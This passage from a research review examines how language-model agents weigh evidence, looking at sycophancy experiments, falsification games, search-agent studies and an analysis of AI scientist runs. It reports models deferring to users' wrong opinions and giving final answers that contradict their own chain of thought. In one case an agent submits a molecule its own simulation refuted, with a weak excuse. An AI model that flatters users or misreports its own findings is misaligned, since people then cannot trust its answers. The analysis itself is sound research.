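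Removing only the most influential message would have left other copies of the claim in the context window, so someone who did this might have wrongly concluded that the agents were clinging to a discredited belief, like the students who had been falsely told that they could recognize suicide notes. The agents may still have been wrong to count the copies separately. Five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 243, while five copies of one such report still have a ratio of 3. People make a similar mistake. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues in which students rated repeated statements as more likely to be valid than statements they had seen once, whether or not the statements were true.

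### Is the user's opinion treated as evidence?

A user's opinion may be informative, so it can be rational for a model to change its answer somewhat in response. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this rational change from sycophancy by comparing the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's. They asked models for probabilities in three tasks: forecasting how a conversation would end, judging whether an action was moral, and judging whether it was culturally acceptable. Each prompt gave no opinion, attributed an opinion to a named third party, or attributed the same opinion to the user. The difference between the models' answers to the last two kinds of prompt is the extra effect of the opinion being the user's.

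The table shows how far each opinion moved the models' log-odds.

| Model | Stranger's opinion, compared with none | Extra effect when the user held it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

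For GPT-4o mini, a stranger's opinion had about four-fifths of the effect of the user's opinion. A test that compared only the user's opinion with no opinion would have counted the whole effect as sycophancy. The remaining fifth would move a probability from 60% to about 62%. For Llama 3.2 1B, the user's opinion had slightly more influence than the log entry with a likelihood ratio of 3 should have, while the stranger's had almost none.

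This comparison assumes that the user and the stranger are equally well informed, which is reasonable for these tasks but not in general. An engineer who asks an agent to diagnose her own system may know things that a stranger doesn't. The comparison also doesn't show that the model's response to the stranger was rational, since a model can overreact to anyone's opinion.

Atwell and colleagues therefore also checked each model's answers against Bayes' rule. They asked the model for the prior probability of an outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens and if it doesn't, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. Bayes' rule determines the last number from the first three. When the prompt included no user opinion, the models' final answers typically missed the correct value by about 30 percentage points, and the error was about as large when the user gave an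 opinion.

The average combines two opposite effects. When the user's opinion raised a model's probability, the error necessarily grew if the probability was already too high, but usually shrank if it was too low. Sycophancy can therefore conceal a failure to give evidence enough weight. If an agent barely responds to a log entry but the user happens to agree with the entry, the agent may still end up near the right probability.

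Training can also shift a model's deference from the user to strangers. Atwell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers, which cut the extra effect of the user's opinion from 1.16 to 0.12. But the effect of a stranger's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model remained easy to influence.

### Authority and quality of evidence

Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, varied the source and the evidence separately. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then showed each model a statement contradicting its position. The statement's source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence ranged from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. The 16 combinations cover both rows of the table and the cases between them.

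Qi and Lerman summarize the response as

$$\text{Trust Elasticity} = \frac{\text{points moved toward the opposing statement}}{\text{authority level} \times \text{evidence level}}$$

where both levels run from 1 to 4. The average was between 0.02 and 0.26 for claims that were clearly false, which they describe as near zero. It was generally higher for claims that exaggerated a real effect or stated something reasonable too absolutely. None of the models consistently moved away from the opposing statement, so there was little sign of backfire.

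The score is a poor measure of whether a model responds to evidence. A model that always moved one point, whatever the source and evidence, would average 0.27. A model that moved four points for a large trial from the World Health Organization, and did not move otherwise, would average 0.016 and seem immune to persuasion. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.26 on clearly false claims could therefore reflect a tendency to move slightly regardless of the evidence. A better measure would be how much further a model moves when the evidence improves and the source stays the same.

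Qi and Lerman report that more authoritative sources moved models further when the evidence was weak. That is sensible if the model believes the attribution, since the World Health Organization is usually more reliable than an anonymous commenter. But each model wrote its own opposing statement, so some differences between models may come from how persuasive those statements were. The experiment also has no ideal observer as a benchmark for how far a model should have moved.

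Models don't always give more weight to authority than to an unsupported statement. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. On average, they gave sycophantic answers 58% of the time after a bare statement of the wrong answer and 45% of the time after an appeal to authority. The bare statement is weaker evidence, so its wording or directness probably mattered more than its strength as evidence.

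*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) separates the influence of the user from that of the evidence more cleanly. After the model has answered a question correctly, the user asserts a different answer and a document supports a third. The model's reply shows whether it kept its original answer, followed the user or followed the document. However, because the documents are false by design, a model that counts as stubborn on this benchmark may be justified in relying on its prior knowledge.

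### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

A changed answer doesn't always mean that the model's reasoning has changed. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged models eight times in a row without new evidence and compared the conclusion of each chain of thought with the final answer. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had correctly answered a question about where tonsillar tissue is found. After a single "Are you sure?", its chain of thought again reached the correct option, C, but its final answer was D.

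On 700 general-knowledge questions, this happened in 50.7% of the cases where Qwen3-32B first abandoned a correct answer. When the researchers switched off its separate reasoning, the figure was 12.8%. They conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it answers.

The mismatch becomes more common with reasoning, but by less than the percentages suggest. Qwen3-32B gave up 30.1% of its correct answers without reasoning and 12.0% with it. The share of all correct answers lost despite correct reasoning rose only from about 4% to 6%, while the share lost along with the reasoning fell from about 26% to 6%. The percentages therefore differ mostly because reasoning prevents the second kind of failure.

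The mismatch seems real. When the researchers used GPT-4o as a second judge on 100 such chains of thought, it found the same conclusion in 86, no clear conclusion in 13, and a different conclusion in one. Having the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on the general-knowledge questions, probably because the reasoning also mentioned the user's wrong suggestion.

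These challenges contained no evidence, but the same mismatch could occur in the bottom row of the table. The agent would then appear to have discounted evidence that it had interpreted correctly in its chain of thought.

### What consistency leaves out

A consistency test asks a model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. The question may be repeated exactly, paraphrased or asked again later in the conversation. If a model gives answer *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the chance that two independent repetitions agree is

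$$C = \sum_i p_i^2$$

This formula includes neither the correct answer nor the evidence. Suppose two agents each blame the payment service in 95 of 100 runs, giving each a *C* of 0.905. Both then see conclusive evidence that authentication is at fault. One now blames authentication in 95 runs, while the other still blames payment in 95. Both agents' consistency is 0.905 before and after the evidence, although only one of them responded to it.

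Consistency tests don't measure evidence grounding, which means that an answer changes when the evidence behind it is removed or reversed. Measuring that requires comparing answers across different evidence, whereas a consistency test compares answers to the same question. Consistency across turns is especially misleading if new evidence arrives between them, because a model can get a perfect score only by ignoring that evidence.

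Consistent errors can also be easy to correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) looked at 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B still got wrong when asked a second time. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. But when the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording. The model might have accepted a wrong answer just as readily, so this doesn't show that it responds well to evidence.

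The model wasn't necessarily confident in these errors, either. When it could decline to answer, it did so on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong and 62% of those it kept getting right. A model can repeat an answer because it has no better guess, which is another reason to be careful about using repeated sampling to measure belief.

Consistency is still a useful goal when the difference between two prompts shouldn't matter. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to respond to a question the same way whether or not the prompt says that the user prefers a wrong answer. A preference about what 2 + 2 equals is not evidence, so the model should ignore it. If the added text were a relevant test result, the same training would teach the model to discount evidence.

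### When the user holds the conclusion

Deference and confirmation bias are hardest to tell apart when the conclusion is the user's own. Suppose an engineer says she suspects the payment service, and the agent finds a log entry that points to authentication. If the agent dismisses the entry, it may be siding with the engineer or favouring the hypothesis it is working on. Experiments that give a search agent a user's wrong hypothesis have this problem, as do experiments in which a saved note records the user's view.

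The agent may not have discounted the entry. Suppose its confidence starts at 0.90 and it treats the engineer's opinion as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of payment. Its odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and the log entry then brings them back to 9:1, or 0.90. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would think the agent had ignored the entry, even though it gave the entry full weight. The agent may have made a different mistake by trusting the engineer too much.

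To avoid this confusion, a researcher can run the agent with and without the log entry while keeping the user's stated belief, *u*, the same:

$$w_u = L(\text{entry}, u) - L(\text{no entry}, u)$$

Here *L* is the agent's log-odds on payment. If the opinion and the entry are independent, *w* should be −1.10 whatever the user believes. A value closer to zero means the agent gave the entry too little weight. The researcher can vary the user's belief separately from the agent's working hypothesis, which is payment in every row below.

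| Who proposed payment | What the user now believes | If the agent defers to the user | If the agent favours its working hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Payment is at fault | Too little weight | Too little weight |
| User | No longer has a view | Correct weight | Too little weight |
| Agent | Has no view | Correct weight | Too little weight |
| Agent | Authentication is at fault | Too much weight | Too little weight |

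The first row is the only one that doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, and it describes what normally happens when a user suggests a wrong hypothesis. The last row distinguishes them best, because there the explanations predict errors in opposite directions. The prompt should also say that the user is guessing and hasn't seen the logs. Otherwise, the agent could reasonably infer that she knows something it doesn't.

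Reversing the user's position can show whether a model is defending an opinion of its own, since a model doing so would not support both sides. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* describes tests of 11 models on a benchmark called ELEPHANT, in which models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

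## Do agents look for evidence against their hypothesis?

A sycophancy test presents the model with a challenge, but an agent working on its own has to look for contrary evidence. It can keep a wrong hypothesis just by never running the test that would refute it. Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task is easy to adapt for studying this in agents.

### The 2-4-6 task as a loop

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) made the task a turn-based game. The model sees three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule and guesses the rule. It then proposes three numbers of its own, learns whether they fit, and guesses again, for 45 rounds. It never learns whether a guess is right. The researchers used 16 hidden rules, such as "all odd" or "descending", with five starting sets for each, for 80 games in total.

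To classify a test, a second model translates the player's latest guess into a short computer program that checks whether the proposed numbers fit the guess. If they do, the test is compatible with the guess, and otherwise it is incompatible. One of the researchers checked 200 of these classifications by hand and found that 197 were right.

In one example game, the starting numbers are 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers are equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and then 4, 6, 6, gets a "yes" each time, and repeats its guess after each test.

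In a second example, where the model has different instructions, it starts with the same guess but tests 2, 4, 6. The guess predicts a "no", but the answer is "yes", so the guess is wrong. The model switches to "all even" and tests 2, 4, 5. The answer is "no", as this rule predicts, and the model keeps the rule.

The starting numbers also fit three other rules in the researchers' collection. The table shows which answer each rule predicts for these tests.

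| Test | All even (the hidden rule) | Each number divides the next | Exactly two are equal | At least one is even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4, 6, 6 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2, 4, 6 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 2, 4, 5 | No | No | No | Yes |

Testing 2, 4, 4 can't distinguish between any of these rules, while testing both 2, 4, 6 and 2, 4, 5 leaves only the right one. But testing 4, 6, 6 also eliminates a rule, even though it fits the model's guess, so a test that fits the guess can still be informative about the alternatives.

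Jhaveri and colleagues tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning. All eleven configurations proposed more compatible tests than incompatible ones. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14, or about one incompatible test for every seven compatible ones, to 0.72. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most games, 73%, with a ratio of 0.66. GPT-4o solved 11%, all with its first guess, so none of its tests led it to the right rule.

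Models with higher ratios tended to solve more games, but the ratio clearly isn't the only factor. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 41% of games, up from 33%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### Two remedies borrowed from psychology

The researchers then tried two instructions that help people with the task. "Think-in-Opposites" is an instruction to pick a feature of the example and test numbers that are opposite in that respect. "Dual-Goal" is an instruction to find two rules, one for sets called DAX (which fit the hidden rule) and one for sets called MED (which don't), so a "no" becomes an example of the second rule.

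| Average share of games solved | No added instruction | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, is the average gain for the models with reasoning. Dual-Goal made the others worse.

It is less clear whether the instructions help by producing more incompatible tests. In another experiment, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, to 1.91 and 2.05. But Qwen3-14B solved 79% of games with or without the instruction, and Qwen3-32B improved only from 77% to 79%. The researchers suggest that the list made the game too easy for strategy to matter. Another possibility is that the instruction mainly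 helps models think of other rules, which the list already supplied.

Models can also learn the habit. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate without the instruction rose from 41% to 64%. Its success rate also rose from 57% to 77% on a different puzzle, in which it had to work out which objects switch on a machine. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned in the same way, solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 mathematics contest within six attempts, up from 33%. The researchers did not run the mathematics test on a model fine-tuned on ordinary game transcripts, so some of that gain may come from fine-tuning in general.

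### Games that only a negative test can win

A compatible test can sometimes refute a guess, as Klayman and Ha pointed out about the human experiments. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and say their hidden rules are generally broad, but some are narrow. If the rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "descending", then 9, 6, 3 is compatible with the guess but would refute it, because 9 and 6 are not prime. A low ratio therefore doesn't always mean poor testing.

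*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses games where this is much less of a problem. The hidden rule is a broad category such as "animal", and the three starting examples come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". A player who guesses "vertebrate" and proposes more vertebrates will always get a "yes". To discover that the guess is too narrow, the player has to propose an animal that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect. Each of 12 models played 100 games of up to 20 turns and stated its hypothesis with every test.

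Some models look for counterexamples most of the time. GPT-5.2-Chat chose examples that fit its hypothesis in only 27% of tests, and it solved 75% of games. Most models without extended reasoning chose such examples in 66% to 82% of tests, and the best of these models solved 41% of games. Across the 12 models, those that chose fitting examples more often tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78).

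Even models that look for counterexamples can run out of good hypotheses. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it guessed at least once that the rule was about the words themselves, such as their all beginning with the same letter. It did this much less often in the games it won.

One weakness is that each model also supplied the "yes" and "no" answers for its own games, in separate calls. For most models, 85% to 95% of the answers that a person checked were right. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that wrong answers had no clear effect on success, but they checked only one test and one guess per game. If 95% of answers are right and errors are independent, a game with 20 answers has a 64% chance of at least one error, and this check would miss most errors. Some players may have lost because they followed false feedback.

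Number and word games have simple hypotheses and instant answers. Gogleva and colleagues instead had agents diagnose simulated organisms by choosing experiments that would distinguish the true fault from other candidates. Only 24.1% of 6,596 experiments did so, compared with 19.2% for random choice. Agents still ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions, but their diagnosis was right in just 30% of those sessions. Choosing better experiments would not have been enough, because agents mostly failed to use the evidence they already had.

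### Evidence found, opened and used

Xiao and Yu examined this distinction in document search. They generated worlds of 19 to 29 documents about invented people and events, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. An agent could search the documents, which returned up to three titles with snippets, or open a document in full.

In one world, the agent is asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three first-hand records from the time name Dagny Vantiel, and three later documents name Maren Corvane. The right answer is Vantiel. In some runs, the user adds that they believe it was Corvane but aren't sure, and asks the agent to check. In the control runs, the agent gets the same question and documents without that remark. Agents get eight tool calls in both cases, and each model is tested on 200 such worlds.

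The researchers recorded whether any document supporting the right answer appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened one, and what it answered. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, has a formula that shows why it helps to separate these steps:

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

Here *d* is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and *r* is the probability that it obtains evidence refuting that answer before it stops. *δ₀* is the probability of the false answer without that evidence, and *δ₁* is the probability with it. A wrong hypothesis can do harm by lowering *r*, which makes the agent more likely to miss the evidence, or by raising *δ₁*, which makes it more likely to give the false answer even when it has the evidence.

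The table shows how the wrong hypothesis affected nine of the ten models. The middle columns are in percentage points, and a negative number means an improvement. The last column is the share of runs in which the agent opened contrary evidence but still ended with the wrong candidate.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Drop in runs that found contrary evidence | Drop in runs that opened it | Wrong after opening, without and with the hypothesis |
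|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 19% and 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 1% and 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 2% and 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 23% and 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% and 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5% and 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% and 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% and 1% |
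| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% and 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence, but in the few runs where they opened it, they rarely gave the wrong answer. Qwen3-Next usually had it in the search results but often didn't open it. GLM-5 opened it about as often as before, in 74% of runs, but still gave the wrong answer in a quarter of those. These errors make up about 18% of all its runs and account for most of its loss.

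Xiao and Yu detected no effect on the last three Claude models. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the results were precise enough to rule out an average loss of more than five points.

Xiao and Yu excluded the tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison. Only 137 of its 200 control runs were usable, compared with 169 of its runs with the wrong hypothesis. Depending on what the missing answers would have been, the hypothesis could have lowered its score by 17 points or raised it by 30.

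Almost all the documents are very short, with a median of 17 or 18 words. This makes GLM-5's errors more striking, since it is very unlikely to have missed a sentence in a document that short. But it also makes the experiment a poor basis for estimating how often agents would open or understand real documents, which take much longer to read than their snippets.

### Is a one-sided search a biased search?

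The search tool may explain why GPT-5.6 Luna appears to avoid contrary evidence. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14% of the model's queries without a hypothesis and 79% with one. The tool matches keywords, and the documents on each side use different vocabulary, so a query about Corvane returns the documents that favour Corvane.

Searching for Corvane is a natural way to check whether Corvane wrote the tables. It is a positive test, and in these worlds, as in Wason's game, it will probably return only support. On the real web, however, a search for a common false attribution often turns up a page correcting it. Luna should still have tried a query without the name, but the fact that it didn't doesn't show that it preferred to find support for Corvane.

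When the user named the right candidate, Luna's accuracy rose by 30.5 points, as we would expect if Luna mostly looked up whichever name the user gave it.

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) shows that a query's wording can substantially change which evidence is retrieved, even when an agent has no conclusion to defend. A model wrote imaginary fact-checking documents with different slants, which served as queries for real evidence on 500 claims. For any two slants, only 42% to 56% of the documents retrieved by either query were retrieved by both. However, the effect on the final verdicts was modest.

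A researcher could test this explanation by removing the user's candidate from Luna's queries and rerunning them. If the contrary documents then appeared, the name in the query would have been enough to keep them out of the results.

These results also don't show that agents protect their own hypotheses, because an agent that follows the user's suggestion may just be deferring to the user. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. Accuracy changed by between −6.0 and 9.5 points, but the only effect they detected was GLM-5's 9.5-point improvement. However, the names were invented, so an agent had no basis for a specific guess before searching and probably had little tendency to protect whatever it wrote.

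### Following a dead end

An agent can also miss contrary evidence because it keeps following an unproductive plan. Xiao and Yu tested this with questions that take several steps to answer, such as which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One trail of documents leads through the curator to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another leads through the organizing committee to an unrelated company.

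The researchers gave each agent a record of up to ten searches along the wrong trail, formatted as the agent's own earlier tool calls. The agent could then make 12 more calls. It counted as having switched to the right trail if at least one new search returned mostly documents from that trail.

Qwen3-Next switched in every run when its history contained no earlier work, but in 23.5% of runs after ten dead-end searches. Any long history might distract a model, so the researchers also tested a neutral history of about the same length, made from documents unrelated to either trail. With that history, the model switched in 87% of runs. The length and format of the history therefore explain 13 percentage points of the drop, and the dead-end content explains the other 63.5.

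Seven other models also switched less often after a dead-end history than after a neutral one, but only by 3.6 to 17.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 always switched. Fable 5 was not included because its safety filter blocked the invented tool calls.

This looks like the escalation of commitment seen in people, but Qwen3-Next's behaviour may have a simpler explanation. The prompt told the agent to continue from where it left off, which a model could take as an instruction to stay on the same trail. In another version, the agent did its own searching, but the researchers rigged the first five result pages to favour the dead end. Qwen3-Next usually stopped before it reached an ordinary search, but it switched in 24 of the 25 runs where it reached one.

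Xiao and Yu also tested whether switching depends on who did the earlier searches. They summarized the same searches in a few lines and described them either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant. They detected no difference in switching for any of the ten models. For eight of them, the results were precise enough to rule out an average difference of more than five points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the searches were described as a previous assistant's. Attachment to its own work would produce the opposite result, though the difference could be chance.

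This is good evidence that merely telling an agent the work is its own has little effect. It is weaker evidence about ownership in general, because both summaries were in the user's message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that models trust their own answers more, tested this by moving the answer between the user's turn and the assistant's. A fuller test would move the dead-end searches in the same way.

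### When the order of results matters

The effect Xiao and Yu found when they swapped two search results almost disappeared when agents didn't have to search. In the search version, the first page held one document for the right candidate, one for the wrong candidate and one irrelevant document. When the researchers instead put all the relevant documents in the prompt in full and varied which came first, they detected no effect of order for nine of the ten models and a difference of 7.5 points for Qwen3-Next.

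However, the two versions also differed in their balance of evidence. The full set had three documents for the right candidate and two for the wrong one, while an agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had one for each. That gave it little reason to prefer either candidate, so the order may have decided its choice. Many agents declined to choose, including GLM-5 in 89% of runs.

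The same model can fail at different steps in different tasks. When the misleading document came first, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the wrong candidate in 69% of the runs in which it had opened the right candidate's document, so its failures are not limited to finding evidence. In the experiment with a user's wrong hypothesis, it opened contrary evidence in 66 runs and never chose the wrong candidate afterwards.

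### Telling agents to look for contrary evidence

An obvious remedy is to ask agents for contrary evidence. Xiao and Yu tried two instructions on six models that had received a wrong hypothesis. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering, and the other told it to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen. The table shows the changes in percentage points compared with no added instruction.

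| Model | Search for evidence against: opened contrary evidence | Search for evidence against: accuracy | Read both sides: opened contrary evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
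| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

For the GPT-5.6 models, which had mostly failed to find contrary evidence, accuracy rose about as much as the opening rate did. The instruction to read both sides helped them less, perhaps because an agent that has searched only for Corvane hasn't seen another candidate to read about.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more contrary evidence and became less accurate, possibly because the instruction refers to the agent's leading hypothesis, which may no longer be the user's. If MiniMax had already moved to the right answer, searching for evidence against it would bring up the misleading documents. Xiao and Yu didn't test this explanation, and it might not explain the loss of accuracy under the other instruction.

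With the instruction, GLM-5 became much more accurate without opening much more evidence. Its accuracy rose by 30.1 points, more than the 21.2 points by which the wrong hypothesis had lowered it. GLM-5 had declined to choose in about a fifth of runs, with or without a hypothesis, and the instruction may have made it more willing to choose.

These results don't show whether the instructions are safe to use in general, because Xiao and Yu tried them only when the user was wrong. An instruction that simply made agents distrust the user would also appear to work well in this experiment. To rule that out, researchers would have to check that agents keep a correct hypothesis when told to look for evidence against it.

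Similar instructions have had mixed results on longer and more realistic documents. In *DRNOISE*, an agent has to piece together an answer from business records, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate and made all its deliveries on time. *DRNOISE* then adds one plausible summary that states a wrong answer outright. This tests whether the agent keeps checking once an easy answer appears, but not whether it defends a hypothesis, since it starts without one.

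Adding the summary cut GPT-5.4's average accuracy from 82% to 16%. The agent stopped after an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it retrieved a complete set of records in 16% of runs instead of 45%. When the researchers put all the records and the false summary directly into the prompt, GPT-5.4 answered 91 of 100 questions correctly. It could usually work out that the summary was wrong when it had all the records, but it rarely gathered enough evidence to do so on its own.

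The searching agent got 12 of 100 questions right in one run. Adding a general instruction to verify the evidence raised this to 28, while two more specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from the underlying records, raised it to 67 and 64. But the specific instructions indicated which kind of document was misleading, and a user would not normally know that in advance.

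## Do agents revise a hypothesis their own results contradict?

An agent that runs its own experiments will sometimes get a result that contradicts its hypothesis. The largest study of what agents do next is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 68% figure that Science News reported. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight areas of science, using three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b) and two simple scaffolds, one of which had the model write out its reasoning between tool calls.

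In four of the areas, such as setting up a molecular simulation, the agent mostly has to carry out known steps. Three require it to form and test hypotheses: identifying a molecule from its spectra, finding out which ions are in a solution, and working out the layout of a hidden circuit. Planning a chemical synthesis falls in between.

### Turning a run into a graph

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 convert 619 of the runs into graphs in two passes. It first labelled the parts of each message with types such as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment and commitment to an answer, then drew arrows between them. Evidence can "inform" a judgment or "contradict" a hypothesis, and one hypothesis can "update to" another.

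They then searched the graphs for specific patterns. A hypothesis counts as untested if no arrow leads from it to a test. Evidence counts as ignored if nothing later in the graph draws on it. Revision after refutation requires a path from an old hypothesis through evidence to a new one.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule, partly from a spectrum that shows how many hydrogen atoms share each chemical environment. It hypothesized an isopropyl ester, which has a group of six equivalent hydrogens. To test this, it simulated the ester's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogens where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It still submitted the isopropyl ester, writing in its final answer that simulations can have errors.

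The graph of this run goes from the hypothesis to the test, the evidence and a judgment, then back to the hypothesis along an arrow marked "contradicts". No "update" arrow follows, so the run counts as a contradiction without repair.

The agent's excuse was poor, because the number of hydrogens follows directly from the structure and an imprecise simulation would not change three to six. The agent also listed a four-line signal in the real spectrum as key evidence for its answer. A hydrogen with three neighbours normally gives four lines, but the relevant hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbours and should give seven, so the signal was evidence against the answer. This looks a lot like defending a conclusion, though the agent may also have had nothing better to submit. It had a limited number of steps and had to give an answer even if it ruled out its only candidate.

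### What the rates count

Agents revised a hypothesis after refutation in 26% of runs. They ignored at least one piece of evidence in 68% and made at least one untested claim in 53%. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the researchers, told Science News that even when the evidence against a line of investigation is clear, the AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan". That statement is too strong, since agents did sometimes revise a refuted hypothesis.

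One lapse is enough for a run to count towards the 68%. If a run produces 20 results and the agent ignores each with a probability of only 5.5%, the chance that it ignores at least one is

$$1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$$

The labelling instructions also treat every tool result as evidence, which would include a message confirming that a file was saved. Many ignored results may therefore have had no bearing on any hypothesis.

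The 26% is a share of all runs, including runs where the first hypothesis was right and nothing contradicted it. The results for each model allow a rough estimate of how often agents revised when they had a reason to.

| Model | Ignored some evidence | Made an untested claim | Revised after refutation | Left a contradiction unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 41% | 23% |
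| GPT-4o | 77% | 44% | 21% | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 35% | 72% | 13% | 8% |

If every run with a contradiction belongs in at least one of the last two columns, the sum of those columns is the largest possible share of runs with a contradiction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that sum is 64%, and the agent revised a hypothesis in 41% of all runs. It therefore revised at least once in at least 64% (41/64) of the runs where it met a contradiction. The same calculation gives at least 47% for GPT-4o and 62% for gpt-oss-120b. These estimates cover only contradictions that the agent put into words, because the labelling model could draw an arrow only if the text explicitly supported it. The true rates would be lower if agents overlooked some contradictions altogether.

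The labelling probably also counted some evidence as ignored when agents had used it. Evidence counts as ignored when an arrow is missing, and the labelling model had instructions to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. It also read each run in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss that an agent had used a result much later. Three experts checked 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have judged only the labels and arrows the model had produced, without looking for missing arrows.

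One of the paper's examples suggests that the method can also miss revisions. While setting up a simulation, GPT-4o mistook a folder called SW for a file, which caused an error. Ríos-García and colleagues present this as a run in which the agent never revised a belief. But the script it ran later pointed to a file inside that folder, so the agent had apparently corrected its mistake without writing that it had been wrong.

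The paper also reports some of the rates inconsistently. The introduction to its appendix on reasoning gives the rate of revision after refutation as 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but the detailed results a few pages later give 41% and 21%. The detailed results fit the overall figure of 26% much better.

### Inattention or defence?

The researchers found that agents ignored some evidence in 82% of runs on routine workflows, 66% on synthesis planning and 60% on hypothesis-driven tasks. If agents ignored evidence to protect their hypotheses, the rate should be highest on hypothesis-driven tasks, but it was lowest there. This suggests inattention more than defence of a belief, although routine workflows may also produce more results that aren't needed.

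Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored some evidence in a larger share of its runs than any other model tested, but it also revised its hypotheses in the largest share. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, which gave it more chances to do both.

Another of the paper's examples looks like inattention. While identifying a different molecule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a tool for structures with the right chemical formula and received 20, including the correct answer. It wrote that it would compare them with its data, but then guessed structures one by one without using the list. The list didn't contradict anything the agent had concluded, so the agent had no obvious reason to avoid it.

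A direct test would compare how often agents ignore results that contradict their hypothesis with how often they ignore results that support it. Ríos-García and colleagues do not report this comparison. They write that, unlike human practitioners, agents fail to adapt their reasoning to the task, but they give no results for human scientists on the same tasks. Chemists don't write down what they make of every reading either, so 68% could be high or low by human standards.

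Gogleva and colleagues used their simulated organisms to make a comparison close to the missing one. They gave seven models a working hypothesis, a rival hypothesis, the result each hypothesis predicted and the result of an experiment. Each model had to decide whether to keep or revise the working hypothesis. The result contradicted that hypothesis in 34 cases and supported it in 35.

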